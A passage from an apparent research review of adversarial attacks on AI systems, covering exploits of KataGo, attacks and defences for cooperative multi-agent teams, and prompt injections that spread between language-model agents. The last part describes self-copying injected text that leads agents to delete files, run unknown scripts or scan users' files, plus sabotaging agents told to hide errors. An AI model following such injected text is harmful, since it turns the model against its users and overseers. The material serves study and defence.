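| Hand-built positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic, many capturable stones | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
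| Nine rounds | New cyclic, opens by passing | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The compute figures include training for any earlier adversary that the attack started from, so they overstate the compute needed by an attacker who could download that adversary and train it further.

### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new variants. This training worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and its win rate recovered to the 47% in the table.

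Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from December 2023, after a year of this training, and beat it with another cyclic attack and with a new one, the gift attack. They had started the gift adversary from an early checkpoint that did not yet use cyclic attacks, hoping it would find a different attack.

The gift attack exploits the rule against repeating an earlier board position, which exists to prevent endless games. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. The rule forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The network probably learned to treat such shapes as harmless because similar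 ones are common in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. The adversary learned to make KataGo form a larger, oblong loop and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. It also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits than the adversary trained against that network, which suggests that the earlier attack was far from the strongest possible.

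### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people have already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between defence and attack, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary:

1. Train KataGo on a mixture of 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% self-play, which preserves its normal skill, until its results stop improving.
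2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games or uses up its budget.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

In each round, KataGo at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its resistance to adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played very weak Go. Each time, the adversary found a way to win after further training, at least when KataGo played at low visits.

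All nine adversaries used loops, but they varied the loop's size and position, and especially the shape of the group inside it. Some made large inner groups and others tiny ones. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the inner group before the loop is in danger. KataGo, however, had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

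The last adversary beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The 26% figure in the table includes the original adversary and every round of attack. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, which is under 4% of the compute used to produce the final KataGo, including the earlier rounds of attack.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to defend against them took 282. Tseng and colleagues argue that a defender could train on many more attacks if generating varied ones took less compute. The defensive training made KataGo modestly weaker at ordinary play. The final version was still far above human level but lost 66% of its games against the undefended version at 4,096 visits.

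A defender trained against a series of adversaries may learn only how those adversaries play, so Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries without using the intermediate rounds. Both found cyclic attacks again. One leaves many of its own stones open to capture and finally threatens to cut KataGo's loop of stones at a weak connection. KataGo repairs the connection, which fills one of the loop's last liberties, and then loses the whole group. It could have saved the group by capturing any of several exposed stones.

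### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and spread it across the board layer by layer. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group can survive, which fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional layers.

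It learned entirely from games it played against itself, over 563 GPU-days. Its estimated strength was just below the highest human rating on record at 32,768 visits, and slightly above it at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, without any training against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the program's own training compute. But the program had trained for only a small fraction of the time that KataGo had. The program's vulnerability also appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved.

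Tseng and colleagues doubt that a deeper transformer would do better, although this one had only 16 layers, because the program also lost to cyclic attacks on a 13-by-13 board, where there is less distance to cover, and misjudged a loop that they built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

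### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since convolution has been largely ruled out. Both sides in self-play have the same blind spots. If neither builds loops, neither learns to judge them, and training doesn't penalize mistakes about them.

This explanation fits the evidence well, since loops are rare in normal games and the programs that share the weakness learned in similar ways. But nobody in these studies trained an equally strong Go program by another method, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of self-play. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group, leaves open whether the cause is self-play or the game itself.

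The nine rounds also show that missing examples are only part of the problem. KataGo played thousands of games against opponents that built loops, learned to beat those opponents, and then failed when the inner group had a different shape. Loops vary in size, number of liberties and the state of the groups around them, and there are far too many combinations for a program to practise each one. A defence would need either much more varied training or a network that learns the general idea from fewer examples, as people do. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a population of different opponents, or using the methods behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, but they did not test either.

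### What the defences gained

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. The two new attacks on the nine-round version won most games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The gift attack also quickly became less effective with more search, probably because the mistake it exploits is only a few moves deep.

These three adversaries used 600 visits when they beat KataGo at 512, but most of their success came from their strategy rather than the extra search. When Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits, the adversaries still won 55% to 91% of games, and with no search at all they won 13% to 29%.

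The stronger cyclic attacks became less effective much more slowly as search increased. Any Go program improves with more search, even against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. The defended programs needed more extra search to start beating the strongest adversaries than to start beating such a copy.

It is also hard to know whether a weak attack has reached its limit. Both new adversaries stalled in training against the nine-round KataGo, which could mean that the defence had become strong at high visits. But the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Effective attacks on deep search did exist, since the last adversary of the nine rounds won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 512 visits.

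### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, and nobody appears to have published a test of trained adversaries against them.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of KataGo's current strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game and won the next two, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone advantage and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle of the board, which does not sound like a cyclic attack. Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat an older version of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

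## Attacks on cooperating teams of trained agents

An agent in a team depends on its teammates, unlike a Go program, which faces only an opponent. An attacker who deceives or controls one teammate may be able to defeat the whole team.

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents share one reward, such as a reward for winning a battle in StarCraft II. They usually train together, with access to information about the whole game, and then act separately, each from its own limited view. QMIX, a widely used training method, gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its possible actions. During training, another network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward, and training adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the error in that estimate. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

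Agents trained to cooperate have little experience of teammates that work against them. An agent may have learned to advance because a teammate normally advances beside it, and it will still advance if that teammate stays behind. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) suspected that cooperation makes teams effective but also vulnerable to the failure of one member.

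In their survey *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) sort attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker may alter an agent's observations, actions or incoming messages, or send false messages. Or it may act only through the shared environment, as adversarial opponents of simulated robots do.

### Deceiving one agent

Lin and colleagues let the attacker change the observations of one agent. Many wrong actions by that agent do the team no harm, so the attack must cause one that does. QMIX's estimate of the team's reward is a poor guide to which actions are harmful, because it assumes that every agent chooses its best action. The attack therefore has two steps.

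In the first step, the attacker learns which actions by the victim would hurt the team most. The other agents are frozen, like the victims in Gleave and colleagues' attack, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy for the victim that makes the team's reward as low as possible. Some harmful actions are hard to induce, however, because the victim's network rates them far below its favourite. The attacker's training loss includes a penalty for this:

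$$L = \sum_t \Big[ \big(y_t - Q(o_t, a_t)\big)^2 + \lambda\, d_t^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the usual error between a target value $y_t$ and $Q$, the attacker's estimate of an action's long-term value given the observation $o_t$. The gap $d_t$ is the difference between the victim's ratings of the action it rates highest and of the harmful one.

In the second step, the attacker changes the observation until the victim chooses the harmful action. The observation has only 96 numbers, far fewer than an image, and changing one often moves the ratings of all the actions in the same direction. For instance, making the victim's health appear lower reduces the rating of every action. The attack therefore changes two numbers at a time, selecting pairs that raise the rating of the harmful action while lowering the others. The attacker needs the victim's weights for this step.

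Lin and colleagues tested the attack in StarCraft II battles between two teams of five units. It cut the average reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to the 96 numbers, which range from −1 to 1, added up to 8.3 on average. The deceived unit typically left its team at once, hid until the others were nearly defeated, and then walked towards the enemy.

But the team was already fragile, winning only 3.4% of its battles when the same unit acted at random. Four units can rarely beat five, so most of the damage came from losing the unit's help. The careful choice of perturbation mattered more, because the team still won 28.7% of its battles under the fast gradient sign method, which pushes the unit towards any other action.

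The training method also affects a team's robustness. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a team trained with QMIX and one trained with MAPPO, another common method, both won every battle on the same map when they were not attacked. When their observations were perturbed, the QMIX team won 9.4% of its battles and the MAPPO team won 65.6%. The agents' own networks had the same structure, so the paper attributes the difference to training.

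### A traitor that misleads its teammates

An attacker might instead take over one agent completely, for example by hacking a robot. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained such a compromised agent alongside a fixed team. During training, the attacker can see the full game state but not the teammates' weights. After training, the compromised agent acts only on its own observations.

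The traitor earns a reward when the team does badly, plus a bonus for influencing its teammates. A natural measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much the traitor's action $a^\alpha$ reveals about a teammate's next action $a_i$:

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i) = H(a_i) - H(a_i \mid a^\alpha)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms are conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. The traitor can raise this number without influencing anyone. If it goes north whenever a teammate is about to go north, its action reveals a lot about the teammate's, and the second term shrinks. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term.

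The remaining term would reward any unpredictable behaviour by a teammate, whether or not it hurts the team. They replace it with a measure of how close each teammate is to a harmful target action. A network trained on recorded play predicts the teammates' next actions. If $\bar p_i$ is the prediction for teammate $i$, averaged over what the traitor might do, and $e_i$ puts all the probability on the target action, the bonus for games with a fixed list of actions is

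$$-\sum_i \|\bar p_i - e_i\|_1$$

Suppose one teammate's target action is to retreat. If its predicted probability of retreating is 0.1, the teammate contributes −1.8 to the bonus. If the traitor's behaviour raises that probability to 0.4, the teammate contributes −1.2.

Another agent, trained by trial and error at the same time, picks the targets. It earns its reward when the team fails, so it learns to pick combinations of actions that hurt the team and that the traitor can bring about. The traitor acts without it after training.

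Li and colleagues compared the attack with four others, including those that Gleave, Wu, Guo and their respective colleagues developed for two-player games. The attack by Li and colleagues did the most damage in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 tasks were in StarCraft II, and in the other six several agents jointly controlled one robot body. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the traitor split its team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The units also fired at different enemies instead of destroying them one by one. Restoring the dropped term made the attack less damaging than Gleave and colleagues' on one of the two tasks used to test the change.

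Li and colleagues also tested ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the four older attacks, the traitor drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot left the group and joined the traitor. Li and colleagues call this the first successful attack on a real robot swarm, but its effect was modest, because most of the robots still gathered.

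### Choosing which message to alter

Many teams exchange messages, and an attacker who intercepts them can alter them, as with the feature maps that vehicles share. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) asked which messages are worth altering, for which recipient, and when. They assumed that the attacker knows every agent's weights.

For each agent $i$, the attack computes the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to every number in every message the agent receives. The score for the message from agent $j$ is the sum of the sizes of these gradients:

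$$P(i, j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j \to i,\,k}} \right|$$

For each agent, the attacker selects the highest-scoring messages and adds up their scores. It targets the agent with the largest total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the attacker may alter two messages, and one agent receives three messages that score 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9. That agent's total is 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. If no other agent has a higher total and the threshold is 2, the attacker alters the second and third messages.

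The usual loss rewards any change of action, even to one that is nearly as good. Standen and colleagues propose one loss that aims for the action the agent rates worst, and another that gives each action a weight according to how much worse it is than the best:

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_a \big(\max Q - Q(a)\big) \log p(a)}{\sum_a \big(\max Q - Q(a)\big)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the agent's estimate of the value of action $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability computed from those estimates. The attacker raises $L_w$ with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

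The attack worked best in a simulation of road junctions with up to 20 vehicles that shared their observations. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per run. With attacks on a quarter of the time steps, the new method caused 13.6 collisions, compared with 8.1 for the best older timing rule, which attacks when the agent's best and worst actions differ most in value. With attacks on three-quarters of the steps, however, the older rule caused 22.0 collisions and the new method 15.3.

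The choice of messages had little effect at the junctions. With a quarter of the steps attacked, the team's reward fell from −28.2 to −169.8 with selected messages and to −164.2 with random ones. With the usual loss, it fell only to −31.1. The vehicles could only stop or go, so every loss pushed them towards the same alternative, and the difference between losses probably came from timing. The gradient of the usual loss is largest when an agent is undecided, and a wrong choice then lowers the reward only slightly.

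Standen and colleagues report that the new method did best in half of 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, with an average improvement of 42% in those cases. It was much less effective against RIAL, in which agents learn which of four fixed messages to send. At the large junctions, it changed at most 2% of the RIAL actions it targeted. One reason may be that the attacker could move a message by only 1. Each RIAL message is a pair of numbers that are either 1 or −1, so two different messages are at least 2 apart.

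Some attacks helped the teams. In a navigation task, altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption that the agents are well trained, since a well-trained agent's original choice should always be the best one.

### Changing victims during the game

Lin and colleagues always deceived the same agent. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, which picks a new victim at every step and does not need the team's weights. One network takes the game state as input and selects an agent, and another selects the harmful action for that agent. Both learn from a reward that rises as the team's reward falls.

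To induce the action, the attacker first trains a copy of each agent to produce actions that a discriminator can't tell from the agent's own. The attacker then uses Carlini and Wagner's attack on the copy to alter an observation, and feeds that observation to the real agent. Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, but the attacker can read the agents' observations and actions and, under the threat model, can also control their actions during training.

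The experiments cover eight tasks: four in StarCraft II, two in simulated football and two in which agents move to landmarks. The table shows win rates for the StarCraft II and football tasks, because the landmark tasks have no winner. MASafe perturbs every agent's observations, and AMCA searches for the most important agents. The last two columns show results for teams trained with ROMANCE, a defence that exposes the team to many different attackers.

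| Task | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | Minority influence | Lin and colleagues | ROMANCE, no attack | ROMANCE, AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% | 91% | 0% |
| StarCraft II, 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% | 94% | 0% |
| StarCraft II, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% | 90% | 24% |
| StarCraft II, 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% | 84% | 29% |
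| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 91% | 0% |
| Football, three against one | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 21% | 98% | 0% |

Only MASafe did more damage, and it did so just on the two StarCraft II maps with the largest teams, where deceiving one agent has less effect. It also made changes at least twice as large and was easier to detect. These results are for attacks at every time step.

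### Observations and actions together

SAJA, by Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, alters both what an agent observes and what it then does. It uses the team's critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state and all the agents' actions. If $Q$ is the critic, $\mu$ the agents' policies and $s$ the true state, the attack looks for a small change $\delta_s$ to the state and then a small change $\delta_a$ to the resulting actions:

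$$\delta_s^* = \arg\min_{\delta_s} Q\big(s+\delta_s,\, \mu(s+\delta_s)\big), \qquad \delta_a^* = \arg\min_{\delta_a} Q\big(s^*,\, \mu(s^*)+\delta_a\big)$$

where $s^* = s + \delta_s^*$. The critic can be wrong, so the loss also rewards moving the actions away from the original ones. Each part uses 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with at most 0.02 of change per number in the state and 0.05 in the actions.

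Guo and colleagues tested SAJA on teams of three agents chasing one prey and six agents chasing two. In 10 of 12 settings without a defence, it did more damage than attacking only states or only actions. The largest drop in reward was 9.9%, from 194.7 to 175.4, but random changes to both states and actions lowered the same team's reward to 177.2. That 1.8-point difference may be due to chance, because rewards varied by about 90 points between episodes, which makes an average over 2,500 episodes uncertain by nearly 2 points.

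### Training teams against attackers

The most common defence is adversarial training. M3DDPG trains each agent as if the others will change their actions slightly in the most harmful way. Finding that change exactly takes a lot of computation, so M3DDPG approximates it with a single gradient step, as *ROMAX* (2021) explains. PAAD and ATLA instead train the agents against an attacker that learns to alter their observations. The table shows how teams with these defences performed when SAJA attacked three agents. MADDPG and FACMAC are the underlying training methods.

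| Team | No attack | Random changes | SAJA | Drop under SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, MADDPG | 134.6 | 128.1 | 127.3 | 5.4% |
| The same, with PAAD | 140.4 | 135.5 | 130.7 | 6.9% |
| The same, with ATLA | 122.3 | 120.1 | 113.8 | 7.0% |
| The same, with M3DDPG | 136.3 | 129.8 | 127.4 | 6.6% |
| Six agents, FACMAC | 311.6 | 304.4 | 296.6 | 4.8% |
| The same, with PAAD | 314.4 | 299.6 | 299.3 | 4.8% |
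| The same, with ATLA | 316.3 | 311.1 | 306.2 | 3.2% |

None of the three defences stopped SAJA from reducing the team's reward. In the three-agent task, the defended teams lost a larger share of their reward than the undefended one. Guo and colleagues think this is because better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients. The team with PAAD still earned a higher reward under attack than the undefended team, and all the losses were small.

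ROMANCE evolves a population of attackers to keep a team from adapting to a single one, selecting attackers that lower the team's reward and differ from each other (*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). ERNIE penalises policies that change sharply when observations change slightly. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used both as standard comparisons. However, the AdapAM attack beat teams trained with ROMANCE as easily as ordinary teams. None of these methods guarantees that a team can withstand a particular number of bad agents.

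### Doubting teammates

M3DDPG treats every teammate as a possible enemy all the time, which can make agents too cautious to cooperate. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) have each agent estimate who is disloyal and act accordingly. At the start of an episode, each agent has a hidden type, loyal or adversarial, and $\theta$ lists the types. If $V_\theta$ is the team's expected reward under those types and $H$ is what an agent has seen so far, a policy $\pi$ can aim for either of two goals:

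$$\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's policy. The objective on the left uses fixed probabilities for who the traitor is, and the one on the right updates them as the game goes on. Suppose a teammate has a 25% chance of being the traitor, and that in this situation a traitor would retreat 80% of the time and a loyal agent 20%. After one retreat, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 57%, and after a second to 84%.

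Exact updating requires knowing the teammates' policies, so a network estimates the odds from the agent's own history. It learns from games in which the true types are known. Li and colleagues proved that, with exact updating, the adaptive policy eventually does at least as well against the worst traitor as the policy with fixed odds. The proof applies as playing time approaches infinity, so it gives little assurance about a traitor that cooperates for most of a short game and then attacks.

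The defence assumes one traitor per episode. Li and colleagues tested it on a simple matrix game, a foraging game for four agents, and a StarCraft II battle of four units against three. After training each team, they trained a new traitor against it, which makes the test adaptive. In all three games, the defended team came close to the maximum reward possible under attack and matched a version given the traitor's identity. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the defence beat the other methods by about 6% in the simpler games and 25% in StarCraft II.

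In the StarCraft II battle, a traitor could lure away two of M3DDPG's units and leave the last one facing three enemies. The new team's units stayed together, and healthy ones shielded the wounded. This battle suits the defence because three loyal units can still beat three enemies. In Lin and colleagues' five-against-five battles, a team that recognised the traitor would still have lacked its firepower.

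### Voting over subsets of messages

If only the messages are suspect, an agent can choose its action by a vote that has a mathematical guarantee of robustness. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) trains each agent to act on a small random subset of its messages. After training, the agent works out an action for every subset of that size and takes the most common one, much as PointGuard votes over subsets of a point cloud. If the actions are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median.

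With $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages. If the attacker controls $C$ of them and each subset has $k$ messages, the guarantee for the median requires that more than half of the subsets contain no false message:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

An agent that receives eight messages can form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs are clean, which is just over half. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails. Acting on single messages would restore the guarantee, since five of the eight are clean, but it would give the agent less information for each decision. In general, the method can tolerate any number of false messages below half, no matter how much the attacker changes them.

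When an agent chooses among fixed actions, the winning action is guaranteed to be one that at least one clean subset would have chosen, if it gets enough votes (at least 14 of 28 in this example). For continuous actions, the result is guaranteed only to lie between values that clean subsets would have chosen. Sun and colleagues point out that if clean messages suggest 40 and 50 miles an hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if some suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, the attacker can add votes for going straight ahead and make that the median.

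Sun and colleagues tested the voting defence, using pairs of messages, on teams of nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock. Their strongest attacker learned by trial and error how to mislead the defended agent. With one or two false messages, that agent did about as well as without an attack, and with three it still did better than the alternatives. Adversarial training against two learned attackers worked no better than no defence, because the attacker could change messages in ways that training had not covered. Under strong attacks, agents without the voting defence sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages.

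The vote also relies on honest messages containing overlapping information. If only one teammate has seen a danger, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 may outvote the warning even when every message is honest.

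## Attacks that spread between language-model agents

An altered message harms a trained team through the agents that receive it, and if they pass it on, it can also reach agents the attacker never contacted. This can happen between language-model agents, which are programs that use a model trained on text to decide what to do next, such as search files, run code or write to another agent. The model receives both the user's request and other agents' messages as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a message as if the user had given it. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

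### An image that spreads in conversation

An early attack of this kind came directly from the work on images. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, altered one picture so that it would spread through a simulated population of chatting agents. Each agent had a model that handles both pictures and text, a record of its last three exchanges, and an album of ten pictures. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and each pair went through three steps:

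1. The questioner writes a short plan, and a retrieval program picks the picture in the questioner's album that best matches it.
2. The questioner writes a question about the picture and sends both to the answerer.
3. The answerer replies and adds the picture to its own album, which pushes out the oldest one.

The altered picture has to match any plan better than the other pictures do, make the questioner write a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker, and make the answerer repeat it. Gu and colleagues wrote a loss for each goal and minimised the sum over 512 recorded exchanges. They limited the change to the picture, for instance to the commonly used limit of 8 per colour value. The retrieval program and the album do the copying, so the attack doesn't have to make the model copy anything.

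The main tests used 256 agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and started with the picture in one agent's album. With a limit of 8 and varied conversations, 82% of the agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16 and 98% in round 24. The attack also worked on another model, InstructBLIP, and on a population split evenly between the two models. Ordinary prompt injections, whether typed or written into a picture, infected no agents.

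In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected before round 32. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started with the picture in 1,024 albums, so the simulation doesn't directly show an infection spreading from one agent to a million.

### When the infection dies out

Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the picture, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean answerer, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. A pair has a carrying questioner and a clean answerer with probability $c(1-c)$, and there are half as many pairs as agents, so

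$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The share of carriers approaches $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$ if $\beta > 2\gamma$; otherwise, the infection dies out. For example, when $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the share settles at 75%, but raising $\gamma$ to 0.4 eliminates the infection.

The time needed to infect a whole population grows only with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with $\beta = 1$ and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Their calculation treats time as continuous. In discrete rounds, the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds.

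A defence therefore has to lower $\beta$ or raise $\gamma$. Shorter albums raise $\gamma$, but cutting them from ten pictures to two only delayed 90% infection from round 18 to about round 24. *Cowpox* (2025) instead releases a second picture, a "cure" that agents spread in place of the harmful one. The paper proves that all infected agents recover if the conversations go on long enough.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that the cured agents keep retrieving the same picture, which makes their conversations alike. In the defence they propose, each agent first rehearses conversations with itself in several invented roles. An infected agent keeps retrieving the same picture whatever its role, while a healthy one retrieves different pictures. If both the pictures and the wording vary too little, the defence deletes the newest picture, or repeatedly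 halves the album to find an older picture that caused the infection.

In tests with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, no more than seven ever produced the harmful output. With Cowpox, which cures agents after infection, the count often reached nearly all of them. This comparison puts Cowpox at a disadvantage because the count includes agents that later recovered.

These tests used the original Agent Smith attack. An attacker who knew about the rehearsals could design a picture that comes up less often. An agent receives a picture every second round on average, so each picture stays in a ten-picture album for about 20 rounds. This puts $\gamma$ at roughly 0.05, and a picture that escaped detection would need a $\beta$ of only a little over 0.1 to keep spreading.

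### Altered messages and the shape of the team

Most later attacks use text, for which there is no agreed measure of a small change. Deleting "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Researchers therefore mostly restrict where the attacker can write and count how often the agents do what the attacker wants. Words also cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so in many of these attacks another language model writes the text, checks the result and revises it.

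*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can intercept the messages to one agent but change nothing else. An outside model reads each message, evaluates how well its earlier instructions worked, and writes new ones for that agent, whose replies then mislead its teammates. The table shows how often the whole team did what the attacker wanted when every agent ran on GPT-4o.

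| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the letter of a biology answer | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add a function to code that scans the user's files | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refuse to answer biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

The first row suggests that discussion protects a team, because teammates can notice a wrong answer. But the victim's position mattered just as much. In the fully connected team, the attack's success rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the last speaker instead of the second. The teams also differed in size, from three agents to six.

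Narrow roles gave better protection in ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. Intercepting messages to its chief executive or product officer never worked. He and colleagues attribute this to the fixed goal and output of each phase. Intercepting messages to the two roles that take part in coding worked 45% to 69% of the time. In MetaGPT, a similar system organised as a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever role was targeted.

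Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one faulty agent harms a team. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hidden mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talk to each other, and 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent compares several answers. They tested only two systems of each kind, and the comparison may favour hierarchies because one chain and one flat team did only programming, the task that errors damaged most.

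Huang and colleagues also tried telling every agent to challenge what it receives, and adding an inspector that corrects messages. Together, these defenses recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems. The faulty agents had instructions to hide their errors, but none for evading these checks. Sabotage was also more effective with a more capable model. Rewriting an agent's instructions lowered the teams' performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o.

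### Text that copies itself

An instruction that includes a command to copy it word for word keeps its strength as it spreads, because every exact copy is as complete as the first. It differs in this way from a false feature map, which weakens when a vehicle averages it with genuine ones.

Morris II, an early demonstration, used email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when writing new ones. The attacker's message contained a harmful task and an instruction to reproduce the message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a test of 20 successive hops, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the text and carried out its task nearly 100% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64% of the time. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) credits Lee and Tiwari with first showing, in 2024, that such prompts spread across connected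 agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) showed such text infecting an agent, taking lasting control through its configuration files, and spreading to other agents, all in a production-scale agent ecosystem.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested more recent models, though newer ones have since appeared. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The contents of one of these files became part of the agent's standing instructions in the next session. A language model wrote candidate texts meant to spread between agents, received the records of the conversations, and revised the most successful texts.

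This search found texts that spread for each of four actions: placing an advertisement in a file, secretly marking a user's code, deleting personal files, and running an unknown installation script. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant. Carriers with the text in their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for carriers that had saved it elsewhere. At the 55% rate, a text keeps spreading if each carrier meets at least two other agents.

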